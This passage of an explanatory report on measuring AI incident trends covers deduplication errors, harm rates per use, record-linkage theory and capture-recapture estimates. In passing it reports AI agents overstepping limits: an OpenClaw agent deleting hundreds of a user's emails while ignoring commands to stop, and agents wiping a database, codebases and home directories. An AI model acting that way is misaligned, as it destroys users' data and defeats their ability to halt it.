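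The review introduced errors of its own. Reviewers counted the five Replit posts as five incidents, although two described the same deletion of a company's database, two described the same wiped codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of several agents' failures. An editor at the AIID would probably have counted two events. *Fortune* also appears to have reported the database deletion in July 2025, three months before the collection began, yet it adds one incident to October and another to December. Conversely, the reviewers left 11 posts about Claude deleting home directories as a single incident, although the posts span 90 days and the review's criteria treat a span above 60 days as a sign of separate events.

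None of these decisions changes the total of 698 by more than about 10. A single event has a much larger effect. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in November 2025, deleted hundreds of a user's emails and ignored commands to stop, and 112 of the 895 posts were about this event. Deduplication removed 111 of them, out of 197 posts removed in all.

### How one viral event affects a fivefold rise

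In the study's best-known result, Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the period and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number that expressed a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. If people had merely started posting more about misbehaving AI, incidents should have risen about as fast as these two baselines.

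The researchers also tested whether chance could explain the rise. The average went from 2 incidents a day to 10, and two standard tests for a difference between groups gave a probability of less than one in a hundred billion that chance would produce so large a gap. They fitted a growth curve to all 152 days and found an increase of about 47 per cent a month. Adjusting for the daily number of posts in both baselines reduced this to roughly 27 per cent a month, still far more than chance would produce.

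These tests are strong evidence that the number of incidents found on X went up. But they can't detect a counting rule that errs in one direction, because a systematic error can be just as statistically significant as a real change. The email deletion is an example of how much a rule can affect the count.

Each post's ID number on X includes the time of posting. The ID of the post that represents the email deletion in the study corresponds to 23 February 2026, and the group of 112 posts spans 17 days. That fits a group running from 23 February to 12 March, the last day of collection. Even if the representative post was the last in the group, the first could not be earlier than 6 February, three days before the final month began. Nearly all of the posts, and probably all of them, therefore fall in that month.

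If the software had failed to merge any of them, the last month would have had 111 more incidents, for a total of 430, and the rise would have been 6.6-fold. If the same event had gone viral in the first month instead, again with nothing merged, the count would have risen from 177 in the first month to 318 in the last, a 1.8-fold rise that is hardly more than the baseline's 1.7-fold growth. Deduplication was therefore essential, and it seems to have worked in this case, since a story that hundreds of accounts repeat in similar terms is relatively easy to recognise.

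False merges, where the software counts two separate events as one, are harder to find, and they probably make the reported rise look smaller. The software has far more chances to make this mistake in the busy month, because 319 incidents can form more than 50,000 pairs, while 65 can form only 2,080. The reviewers did not check groups of two posts, so any false merges there would remain. The baseline also contains every repeat of a viral story, because the researchers deduplicated only the incidents. Both effects suggest that the true growth in distinct reported cases may have been a little higher than 4.9-fold.

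Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report and a greater tendency among AI systems to misbehave as possible causes of the increase, and say their data cannot separate them. OpenClaw did not exist in the first month of the study, and several coding agents received major updates during the study period. Posts about AI are a poor measure of how many people gave an agent access to their inbox, so the fact that incidents grew faster than those posts does not establish that a typical agent became more likely to ignore its user.

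### Matching new reports to known incidents

AIM and the study of X both involve deciding whether two texts describe the same event, but neither reports a measured error rate for that step. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested a related task on the AIID, using the editors' decisions as the correct answers. They used the October 2024 version of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, and left out issues. They trained language models on three quarters of the reports and held back 475 for testing.

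The software turned each test report's title and text into an embedding and ranked all the incidents by how similar their embeddings were to it. The best model put the right incident in its top three for 98.2 per cent of reports, compared with 58.4 per cent for a traditional search method based on shared words. When the best model used only the titles, its score fell to 77.2 per cent, so a system that reads only headlines would miss many more matches.

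An editor can choose among three suggestions, but a program that merges reports by itself has to rely on the first. Russo and colleagues also report an average score, which counts 1 if the first suggestion is correct, 0.5 if the second is and 0.33 if the third is. The average was 0.963, which implies that the first suggestion was right about 95 per cent of the time. An automatic version would have sent about one report in 20 to the wrong incident.

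Performance was lower when the researchers imitated a growing database by adding the training reports in five batches, sorted by date. The right incident was among the top three for 95.3 per cent of reports after the fifth batch, but the figure had dropped to 88.3 per cent after the third. Matching software that retrains as news arrives could therefore be noticeably worse in some years than in others, which would distort a trend.

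The test may also have been easier than the editors' real work. The AIID's editors write an incident's description after reading its reports, so a test report could resemble the description partly because an editor had used it as a source. When a new report on a developing story arrives, the existing description was written without it.

For anyone counting incidents, the larger limitation is that every test report belonged to an incident already on the list. The software ranked existing incidents and was never tested on recognizing new ones. Yet the first report of each of the 815 incidents, about one report in five, had no existing incident to join. A program that always picked the closest match would attach every new report to an old incident, and the total would never rise. To avoid that, someone has to choose how similar two texts must be before the program merges them. Russo and colleagues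 did not test such a cut-off, and they leave a trial in the AIID's daily editing to future work.

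## Counting people harmed and dividing by use

Even a database that matched every report to the right event would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. The total could double because people used AI more, because they reported incidents more readily, or because each use became riskier.

Automated cars provide a real example of the problem, because companies in the United States have to report crashes to a federal regulator. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes in the regulator's records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, an increase of 90 per cent. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

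### Crashes per million miles

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, publishes the most detailed figures. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It puts the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77, which makes Waymo's rate 82 per cent lower.

Independent researchers have reached a similar result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. They found that Waymo's cars had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, 81 per cent lower than the rate of 1.49 for human drivers.

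Both of Waymo's rates are more than twice the institute's. The periods, places and counting rules all differ. Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to account for injury crashes that drivers never report, while the institute leaves out Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported. Yet the two comparisons differ by only one percentage point. Rules that produce very different rates can produce nearly the same ratio, as long as each researcher counts crashes the same way for Waymo's cars and for human drivers.

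Crash rates per mile are comparable only if both sides count crashes by the same rule. In the institute's data, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, almost twice the human rate of 4.06. But during those years companies had to report even the slightest contact, while few people call the police about a scratched bumper. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 64 of the 372 met that test, which lowered Waymo's rate to 1.28.

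The injury rate also depends on which miles are counted. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of those 64 crashes. Four fifths of the crashes involving empty cars damaged only property, compared with just over half of those involving occupied cars, partly because there was nobody inside to hurt. Empty cars therefore lower the injury rate per mile driven. A city that wants fewer injuries on its streets can reasonably count that as a benefit. Someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi would learn more from injuries per mile with a passenger on board, which Waymo's figures do not include.

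### A method for harms without a mileage counter

Most AI systems have nothing like an odometer. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for comparing harm and exposure in two periods from whatever public evidence exists. The analyst starts by writing a monitoring question with four parts:

- the *subject*, meaning who or what is at risk
- the *opportunity*, meaning what exposes the subject to the harm
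- the *risk event*, meaning the harm to count
- the *timeframe*

One of their questions concerns face recognition. In each calendar year (timeframe), how many of the people arrested by American state or local police (subject) on leads from face recognition (opportunity) were arrested wrongly because the system misidentified them (risk event)? To write this question, the analyst must decide whether to count wrongful arrests by federal agents, and whether to count those that followed a detective's own mistake. If many database records match part of a question but few match all of it, the question is probably too narrow.

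The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in each period, and assigns each estimate to a tier according to its evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Automated-car crashes in the federal records |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Miles driven by all automated cars |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Wrongful arrests after face recognition, if a panel could supply one |
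| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains | A range wider than a factor of 100, or experts who cannot agree |

Confidence in the whole result can be no higher than confidence in its weakest estimate. At Tier 2, incident databases supply just a lower bound on harm, which holds only if the records contain no duplicates and the allegations in them are true.

Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the directions of the two trends place the question in a grid:

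| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence does not show the direction of either trend, the question is *unclassifiable*. Automated cars count as mitigating because people used them more and crashes per mile fell.

A question near the edge of a cell could change cells with a small error, so Mengesha and colleagues carry the uncertainty through the calculation. The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor, *u*. With a factor of 1.5, the estimate of 187 million miles means a 95 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 187 ÷ 1.5 and 187 × 1.5, or about 125 and 281 million. A computer draws a random value for each estimate from a log-normal distribution, which suits positive quantities that may be wrong by a multiple, and then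 calculates

change in harm per use = ln(harm₂ ÷ harm₁) − ln(exposure₂ ÷ exposure₁)

For the cars this is 0.64 − 1.19 = −0.55 at the central estimates, a fall of about 42 per cent. The computer repeats the draw many times and records the cell each time. A draw counts as unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5 per cent of flat.

The method also adjusts for trends whose direction is uncertain. If exposure rose in 51 per cent of draws and fell in 49 per cent, nearly every draw would land in a cell even though the direction was unclear. So for each trend the method subtracts the smaller share from the larger, which leaves 2 per cent for exposure in this example. It then multiplies the results for the two trends, divides only that much probability among the four cells, and counts the rest as unclassifiable. The cars score 91 per cent mitigating, 7 per cent unclassifiable and 2 per cent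 escalating.

The method has no formula for choosing *u*, so these percentages depend on the analyst's view of how good the estimates are. If the analyst doubted the mileage more and used a factor of 2 instead of 1.5, the same calculation would give mitigating only about 62 per cent.

The mileage estimate for 2025 is somewhat uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's total by its share of the industry, which they took as the average of 49 and 68 per cent. The 49 per cent is Waymo's share of miles, but the 68 per cent is its share of crash reports, which is a poor measure of distance. Using either figure alone gives between about 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles in 2025. Both are below the 2024 rate of 9.4, so this weakness does not reverse the result.

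A change in the reporting rule could explain the fall in the rate. In June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of the most minor damage, so the totals for 2024 and 2025 are not fully comparable. Teoh and colleagues judged 78 per cent of earlier reports too minor to involve the police. If the new rule had removed that share from mid-June onwards, the old rule would have produced about 1,780 reports in 2025 and the rate would not have fallen. The rule probably removed a smaller share, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The institute's data are better evidence because they end before the change and use one standard throughout. Waymo's police-reportable crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, while the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

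### Why trends are safer than levels

Mengesha and colleagues trust comparisons between periods more than estimates of the amount of harm because an error that is the same in both periods cancels out, as it does with counting rules. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Surveys suggest that only about 5 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an official body or consumer group, so the true numbers may be about 20 times higher. The exact number of victims is unknown, but if the same share complained in both years, it grew by about half, as complaints did.

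The argument fails if the share of victims who complain changes. The surveys behind the 5 per cent date from 2005 to 2017, so they can't show whether victims became more likely to complain after a year of news about deepfakes. Still, it is more reasonable to assume steady reporting to a complaints office that has worked the same way for years than to assume steady newspaper interest in AI.

### A test against California's crash reports

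To test whether news-based records can recover a real trend, researchers need a reliable independent count of the same harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses records from California, which requires companies that test automated cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. One co-author, McGregor, started the AIID, so he helped test his own database.

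They borrowed from epidemiology the idea that officials can act on the stage of an outbreak without an exact case count, and defined six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. *No evidenced occurrence*: nobody has recorded a case, though cases may exist.
2. *Rare occurrence*: cases appear now and then, at a very low rate.
3. *Rapid expansion and unmitigated*: cases grow faster than use, without effective controls.
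4. *Endemic and unmitigated*: the rate settles at a high level.
5. *Endemic and mitigated*: cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. *Rare and mitigated*: cases are few and mild because the controls work.

Abraham and colleagues compared 75 automated-car incidents from the AIID with California's collision reports over 85 months. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20. They then assigned each month a phase, once from each series, based on how far the month was above or below the average and whether the numbers were rising.

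The phases agreed in 15.3 per cent of months. Shuffling the labels within each series would produce agreement by chance in 9.7 per cent of months on average, so the researchers calculated Cohen's *kappa*, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance.

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, when Mengesha and colleagues asked several people which AIID records matched a question about injuries from automated cars, the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56.

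Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the AIID had no incidents. Those months fell in the phase of no evidenced occurrence, and California had no months in that phase. The labels could agree only in the other 39 months, and they did in 13, against about eight expected by chance. The two series also differ in scope, since the AIID's appears to include crashes outside California and cars with a human at the wheel. A database of news stories might do better on a harm with hundreds of records a year, but for automated cars its monthly counts show almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell.

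Abraham and colleagues had more success when they read the records. They set aside Tesla's cars, which a human supervises, and the few test fleets outside California. They identified three turning points in the remaining records: Waymo's first reported incident in February 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The researchers judged that the period of greatest risk in the state's data fell between the two Cruise dates.

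Abraham and colleagues read the stories on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the risk to the public depends mostly on how far the cars drive. That is plausible for Waymo, but it meant they could detect only growth in use and would miss a software update that made every car less safe. They accept that they found changes in deployment, not in the danger of each mile. Because they also did the reading themselves, a stronger test would give the same stories to experts who did not know California's figures and check whether they chose the same dates.

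### Events, victims or severity

An analyst who divides by mileage still has to choose which harm to count. For face recognition, this choice changes the apparent trend. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID, and it found six records of wrongful arrests for 2022 and six for 2024. The model estimated that the 2022 records covered six people and the 2024 records between 15 and 71, because some of the later records concerned several arrests. A separate list from the American Civil Liberties Union has two documented cases in each year.

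Counting victims is a better way to measure how much harm people suffer than counting events. The total grows with the size of a fraud and stays the same whether editors give a gang's campaign one record or five, provided they count each victim once. But articles often describe the number of victims loosely, and harm is spread very unevenly. For deepfake investment scams, the AIID search found 13 records with an estimated 13 to 1,101 victims in 2024, and 21 records with an estimated 23 to 970,166 victims in 2025. The low estimate rose by about three quarters, while the high estimate multiplied by almost 900.

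The AIID's record of the Taiwanese romance scam, with more than 20,000 alleged victims, raises the same difficulty. Even if the database's other 1,800 or so records averaged ten victims each, this one would exceed their combined total and make its year look catastrophic. A yearly victim total means little unless readers can also see it without its largest record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to count harm from one model when it is spread across many people or many deployments.

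Some researchers weight each incident by its severity. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a public dataset, rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. Each kind has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, for a total of 30 ratings per incident. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses these ratings to study how concentrated harm is. It extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show what share of income goes to the richest, to several kinds of harm at once.

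The ratings are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding them up requires a decision about how many minor harms equal a grave one, and that decision can reverse a trend. In this invented case, minor injuries rise while deaths fall:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries | 100 | 150 | |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 | |
| Every event counts as 1 | 102 | 151 | +48% |
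| A death counts as 5 | 110 | 155 | +41% |
| A death counts as 100 | 300 | 250 | −17% |

*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, avoids part of this problem by tabulating how many incidents received each rating in each category of harm, so that anyone can apply different weights. The table cannot show who was harmed, because the MIT data do not link the ratings to particular groups. The Lorenz analysis treats a rating of zero as an absence of recorded harm, so a harm that journalists overlooked is treated the same as one that never happened.

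### When exposure is a guess

Critics can fairly say that this approach replaces a real count with an invented denominator. The latest survey of face recognition in American cities that Mengesha and colleagues could use dates from 2020, when police in 54 of 268 cities had it. They extrapolated to 2024 in three ways, and their estimates ranged from 20 to 41 per cent of jurisdictions. Even an exact figure would not show how many searches the police ran. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the stars users gave eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone who stars a face-swapping tool may never open it, and a criminal can use it every day without starring it.

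People who cite raw totals are also guessing about exposure, because calling a rise in incidents a rise in risk assumes that use stayed the same. For most AI systems that is clearly wrong. A stated guess can at least be checked against other guesses, as with Waymo's share of the mileage. Abraham and colleagues did this for deepfakes, and under every setting they tried, risk moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. However, all of those settings relied on GitHub stars, so the agreement does not show that the stars measure use. The researchers also used judgement in labelling the later period, which the six-phase rules classed as endemic and mitigated. They changed this to unmitigated because they knew of no measure that had lastingly reduced the risk.

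Companies often have better denominators. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes serious enough to report to the police, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to work out a rate. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) concludes that nobody can know how often other companies' cars crash, because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues want the regulator to require companies to report mileage by month and place. Chatbot companies release selected figures, so Mengesha and colleagues had to apply OpenAI's percentages to rival products when they studied conversations about self-harm. A company that publishes only flattering figures could make its product look safer than it is.

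Finding a denominator for deliberate misuse is harder still, because fraudsters and hackers do not report their attempts, and few people report an attempt that fails. Mengesha and colleagues found no usable count of attacks on large financial firms, and even the count of successes was unreliable. Verizon, a telecoms company that collects breach reports, recorded 117 breaches at such firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the drop to chance and to changes in who sends Verizon data. For investment scams, the most readily available denominator is the 249 million American adults who use the internet, but that number has barely changed since 2023, so dividing by it gives almost the same trend as the raw count.

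They labelled both questions unclassifiable, and argued that even a crude estimate of how many people scammers targeted would be more useful than a precise count of internet users. Abstaining is better than inventing a trend, but it leaves officials with only the totals that the method was supposed to replace for fraud and hacking, where much of the public concern lies.

A falling injury rate can also draw attention away from a growing number of injuries, and hospitals have to treat every injured person however many miles the cars drove. Mengesha and colleagues therefore say that nobody should read a label such as "mitigating" without the estimates behind it, and that a large harm that is concentrating may be more urgent than a small one that is escalating. They add that a full account would subtract the harm that AI prevents. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than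 human drivers would have had over the same distance. The number of injuries this prevented depends on how many of those miles people would otherwise have driven themselves and how much traffic the robotaxis added.

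## How matching errors change a total and its trend

Matching errors can change a trend even when the counting rules stay the same. The effect of missed matches and false matches on the total depends on how many reports each event attracts and how many records the database compares, and both can change a great deal under the same rules. Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels because stable biases "cancel out" between periods when the measurement protocol stays fixed. This is true of any bias that multiplies every year's total by the same factor, but not of matching errors.

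### Weighing a pair of reports

Government statisticians faced the same problem in the 1960s, when they wanted computers to find records of the same person in two large files despite misspelt names and changes of address. Two Canadian statisticians gave the task, known as *record linkage*, its mathematical theory in 1969. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, compare two records feature by feature and attach two probabilities to each feature:

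- *m* is the probability that the feature agrees if the records describe the same person or event.
- *u* is the probability that it agrees if they describe different ones.

A feature that agrees adds log(m/u) to the pair's score. A feature that disagrees adds log((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative, and a missing feature adds nothing. With logarithms to base 2, each additional point doubles the odds that the records match. Two records that share a rare surname score higher than two that share a common one, because records that don't match seldom share a rare surname by chance.

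The same calculation works for news reports. Russo and colleagues reprint two reports from the AIID about an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reports 54 workers treated, and the other reports 24 sent to hospital. One report mentions the health department of West Windsor, while the other puts the warehouse in Robbinsville. The probabilities below are invented, but the agreements and disagreements come from the two reports.

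| Feature | Agrees? | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | 0.96 | 0.06 | +4.0 |
| Bear repellent | Yes | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.8 |
| Same week | Yes | 0.80 | 0.0125 | +6.0 |
| Town | No | 0.76 | 0.04 | −2.0 |
| Number of workers in the headline | No | 0.55 | 0.10 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | | +16.8 |

A score of 16.8 multiplies the odds of a match by about 115,000, but the starting odds are very low. The 3,805 reports in that version of the AIID form 7.2 million pairs, and only about one pair in 1,000 would be a true match if every incident had the average number of reports. Multiplying those starting odds by 115,000 gives odds of roughly 110 to 1 that the two reports describe the same accident, despite the conflicting numbers and towns.

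Most of the evidence comes from the bear repellent. If the two reports had said only that a robot injured warehouse workers, *u* for that feature might be 0.02, its weight would fall to 5.5, and the odds would drop to less than 6 to 1. A program that merged every such pair would be wrong about one time in seven.

Fellegi and Sunter therefore use two thresholds. The program links pairs that score above the upper one, keeps apart those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. They proved that for any chosen rates of false and missed matches, this procedure leaves the fewest pairs for people to check. Manual checking is expensive, and an operator can avoid it by making the two thresholds equal, but then the program decides every doubtful pair by its score alone.

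News reports don't fully meet two of the theory's assumptions. First, the weights can be added up only if the features are independent among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. But two unrelated stories about Amazon are more likely than average to both be about warehouse robots, so a match on company and a match on type of accident are partly the same evidence. Second, Fellegi and Sunter allow weights from one occasion to be used on a later one only if the process that generates the records has not changed. A deepfake of a politician selling investments was once distinctive enough to identify an event, but many frauds now share that feature. A program that still gave it the old weight would merge more and more separate frauds.

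### Measured errors on AI news

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how often software makes these mistakes with reports of AI incidents. It tested a program on 244,489 pairs of reports, using the links that AIID and AIAAIC had already made between reports and incidents as the correct answers. The non-matching pairs were difficult because they came from the reports that looked most similar.

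The program found 82 per cent of the true matches, but only 51 per cent of the pairs it declared to be matches were correct. Those figures imply an *m* of 0.82 and a *u* of about 0.03 for its verdict. Although *u* was low, the program produced about 7,400 false matches against 7,600 true ones, because about 235,000 of the pairs were non-matches.

The total also depends on how the program groups matched pairs into incidents. In an early trial, Zhang and colleagues let links chain, as in the study of X posts, so two reports that didn't match each other could be grouped through a third that matched both. One cluster grew to more than 260,000 reports, in a project whose final file holds 264,776 reports. They switched to a rule that adds a report to a cluster only if it matches every report already there. The same kind of program then made the opposite mistake, splitting 351 true incidents into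 476 clusters, an average of 1.36 per incident.

The stricter rule also makes a missed match more likely as coverage grows. A report that has to match one earlier report fails 18 per cent of the time. If it has to match five, and the five verdicts are independent, it fails 62 per cent of the time. Similar articles tend to pass or fail together, so the verdicts are surely not independent and the real figure is lower. Even so, the events with the most coverage have the most chances to split.

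### A model of the count

A little algebra shows what such errors do to a yearly total. Suppose *N* real events produce *R* reports. Each event has one first report, which should open a new record, and the other *R* − *N* reports are repeats, which should not. Let *g* be the share of first reports that the database wrongly merges into the record of another event, and *s* the share of repeats that wrongly open a record. Then the total *C* is

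C = N(1 − g) + (R − N)s

With 100 events, 300 reports, *g* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.1, the database total is 95 + 200 × 0.1 = 115. If newspapers triple their coverage of the same events, there are 900 reports and the total is 95 + 800 × 0.1 = 175. The total rises by 52 per cent, although the number of events and both error rates have stayed the same.

Dividing by *N* shows where the rise comes from. Writing *k* for the number of reports per event,

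C ÷ N = (1 − g) + (k − 1)s

Each extra report per event adds *s* records per event. So even with constant error rates, the trend is correct only if the number of reports per event is also steady or *s* is close to zero. If the database above had missed 1 per cent of repeats instead of 10, the tripling of coverage would have raised its total by only 6 per cent.

The model assumes that every report describes exactly one event, which excludes composite narratives. It also assumes that every repeat report has the same chance of not being matched to its event, although AIM's four-day limit makes this much more likely for late articles than for early ones. It treats *g* as fixed however many records the database holds.

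With those limits in mind, Zhang and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of *s* for current software. Their reference incidents average 3.5 reports each. If the test incidents are similar and we ignore false matches, 1.36 clusters per incident implies an *s* of about 0.14. Clusters in their full collection average 4.87 reports. If coverage rose from 3.5 to 4.87 reports per event, the number of records per event would rise from 1.36 to 1.55, so the total would grow by 14 per cent even if the number of events stayed the same.

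Coverage of AI harm can change far more than that. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries per case rose from 8 to about 26, partly because lawsuits and general articles about chatbots and suicide kept the subject in the news. One and three cases are too few to establish a trend, but the researchers' separate estimate, based on companies' usage figures, put the growth in harmful conversations at about 1.7-fold, compared with an almost tenfold rise in entries.

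At the AIID, by contrast, reports per incident seem to have fallen. The October 2024 version had 815 incidents, with 4.7 reports each. By spring 2026 the database had added 645 incidents and at most about 2,060 reports, or 3.2 per new incident. Journalists may have written fewer articles about each event, or contributors may have submitted fewer of them. A rise in missed matches would also produce more records with fewer reports in each, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which happened.

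Missed repeats add the most to a total when a story goes viral. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged 112 posts on X about a single email deletion into one incident, in three stages. A program that missed one repeat in ten would have left about 11 extra incidents. Pooling several databases without matching them is the extreme case, because *s* is then 1 for every event that two of them list. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* pooled 9,705 entries this way from AIM (7,027), AIAAIC (1,478) and the AIID (1,200). A yearly total from such a pool would rise whenever the databases began to cover more of the same events.

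### False matches grow faster than the file

False matches instead lower the total, and by a larger share as the database grows. A database with *n* records contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, any of which could be falsely matched. Suppose a program wrongly merges one pair in 10,000. With 1,000 records there are about 500,000 pairs and 50 false matches, which leaves 950 records. With 5,000 records there are about 12.5 million pairs and 1,250 false matches, which leaves 3,750. The number of events grew fivefold, but the total grew less than fourfold. In the count model, *g* rose from 5 per cent to 25 per cent although the program had not changed.

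At 10,000 records, the average record has one false link to another. In larger files, if the program also groups records that are connected only through other records, false links begin to join a large part of the file into a single cluster, much as happened in Zhang and colleagues' early trial.

Operators therefore avoid comparing every pair of records. Fellegi and Sunter recommended dividing files into blocks and comparing records only within a block, since two files of 100,000 records each would otherwise need 10 billion comparisons. Allmendinger and colleagues, who pooled the three main databases, first joined records that shared an article or an AIID number. They then looked for matches among the remaining records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and a language model judged each group.

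With a window of this kind, false matches depend on how many events fall into one window rather than on the size of the whole archive. That number is what a trend is supposed to measure. If incidents per month rise fivefold, the number of pairs inside each window rises about 25-fold, so the total still understates the growth. The window also raises *s*, because late reports, such as those of a trial, fall outside it.

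*Reflections on modern methods* (Doidge and Harron, 2019), an article for epidemiologists, describes how missed links and false links can offset each other. In the count model, 100 events with 300 reports give a total of 100 if *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.2, because 20 false records replace 20 lost events. An auditor who checked only that year's total would find nothing wrong. If the next year also had 100 events but 900 reports, the database would record 160.

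### Evidence from hospital records

Health researchers have studied linkage errors for longer, and they have large sets of records with a trustworthy identity number, which AI incidents lack. England's national hospital statistics use a fixed rule to identify repeat patients. The rule treats two records as the same person's if the sex, date of birth and National Health Service number all match. If that fails, the rule uses the postcode, with or without a hospital's own patient number.

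*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) applied this rule to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units. Staff at those units check the data by hand, so the study could compare the rule's links with reliable ones.

The rule falsely matched 176 of the 77,810 admissions that had no true match, or 0.2 per cent, and missed 3,609 of the 88,596 true matches, or 4.1 per cent. As a result, 81,243 admissions appeared to have no match instead of 77,810, and the calculated readmission rate was 3.8 per cent too low. Because the designers' priority was to avoid false matches, the rule missed about 20 times as many true matches as it made false ones. Allmendinger and colleagues make the same choice when they tell their model to keep doubtful records separate.

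An error of 4 per cent would hardly matter for most claims about AI incidents, where the reported rises are much larger. But that figure comes from hospital records, which have dates of birth and identity numbers, while news reports have neither. The more useful finding for trends is that the errors were uneven. The odds of a missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and were also higher for younger patients and those with missing address data. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports that systematic reviews have likewise found that vulnerable people are missed more often.

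If a program makes errors more often on some types of case than on others, a change in the mix of cases can change its overall error rate, even if the rate for each type stays the same. Crashes are fairly easy to match, because reports give a place, a date and a make of car. Reports of a scam advert may give none of these. Suppose a program misses 2 per cent of repeat reports about crashes and 20 per cent of those about scams. If crashes account for 80 per cent of reports one year and 20 per cent a few years later, with scams making up the rest, the overall *s* rises from 5.6 to 16.4 per cent. With three reports per event and *g* at 5 per cent, records per event rise by about a fifth.

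*Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* measured how often identifying details were wrong for different groups of patients and different hospitals, and built those differences into the match weights. In simulations this reduced the bias from matching errors, especially when the errors were not random. The equivalent for AI incidents would be separate values of *m* and *u* for crashes, scams, court filings and so on.

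### Estimating the events on neither list

Matching errors are even more harmful when researchers use the overlap between databases to estimate how many events nobody recorded. This method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a new catch is marked. For incidents, two databases serve as the two catches.

Suppose one lists 300 events, another lists 400, and 120 are on both. The second database holds 120 of the first one's 300 events, or 40 per cent. If it catches 40 per cent of all events, and it has 400, there must be 1,000 in total:

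estimated events = (300 × 400) ÷ 120 = 1,000

The two lists together name 580 different events, so the estimate implies that 420 are on neither.

If the matching software finds only 90 of the 120 shared events, the estimate becomes 300 × 400 ÷ 90, or 1,333. Missing a quarter of the matches raises the estimate by a third. If matching was good in one year and poor in the next, the estimate would rise by 333 events even if the true number had not changed. False matches make the overlap look larger, which lowers the estimate.

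The method would not work for AI incidents even with perfect matching, because it requires the two lists to be independent, meaning that an event on the first list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. The AIID and AIM both rely mostly on news, so an event that Reuters covers may well appear in both, and one that no journalist hears about will probably appear in neither.

Suppose there are 1,000 events and newspapers cover 500 of them. One database picks up 300 of those 500 and the other independently picks up 400, so they share 240. The formula gives 300 × 400 ÷ 240 = 500, which is the number of events in the newspapers and leaves out the 500 they didn't cover. If the software finds only half of the 240 shared events, the estimate doubles to 1,000, which matches the true total only because the two errors cancel out.

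*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and security flaws in AI agents, searched 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. It sensibly does not use the duplicates to estimate how many cases it missed, because its sources overlap and are not random samples. An additional list that did not depend on news, such as insurance claims or complaints to a regulator, would improve such an estimate more than a better formula would.

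### Checking a trend

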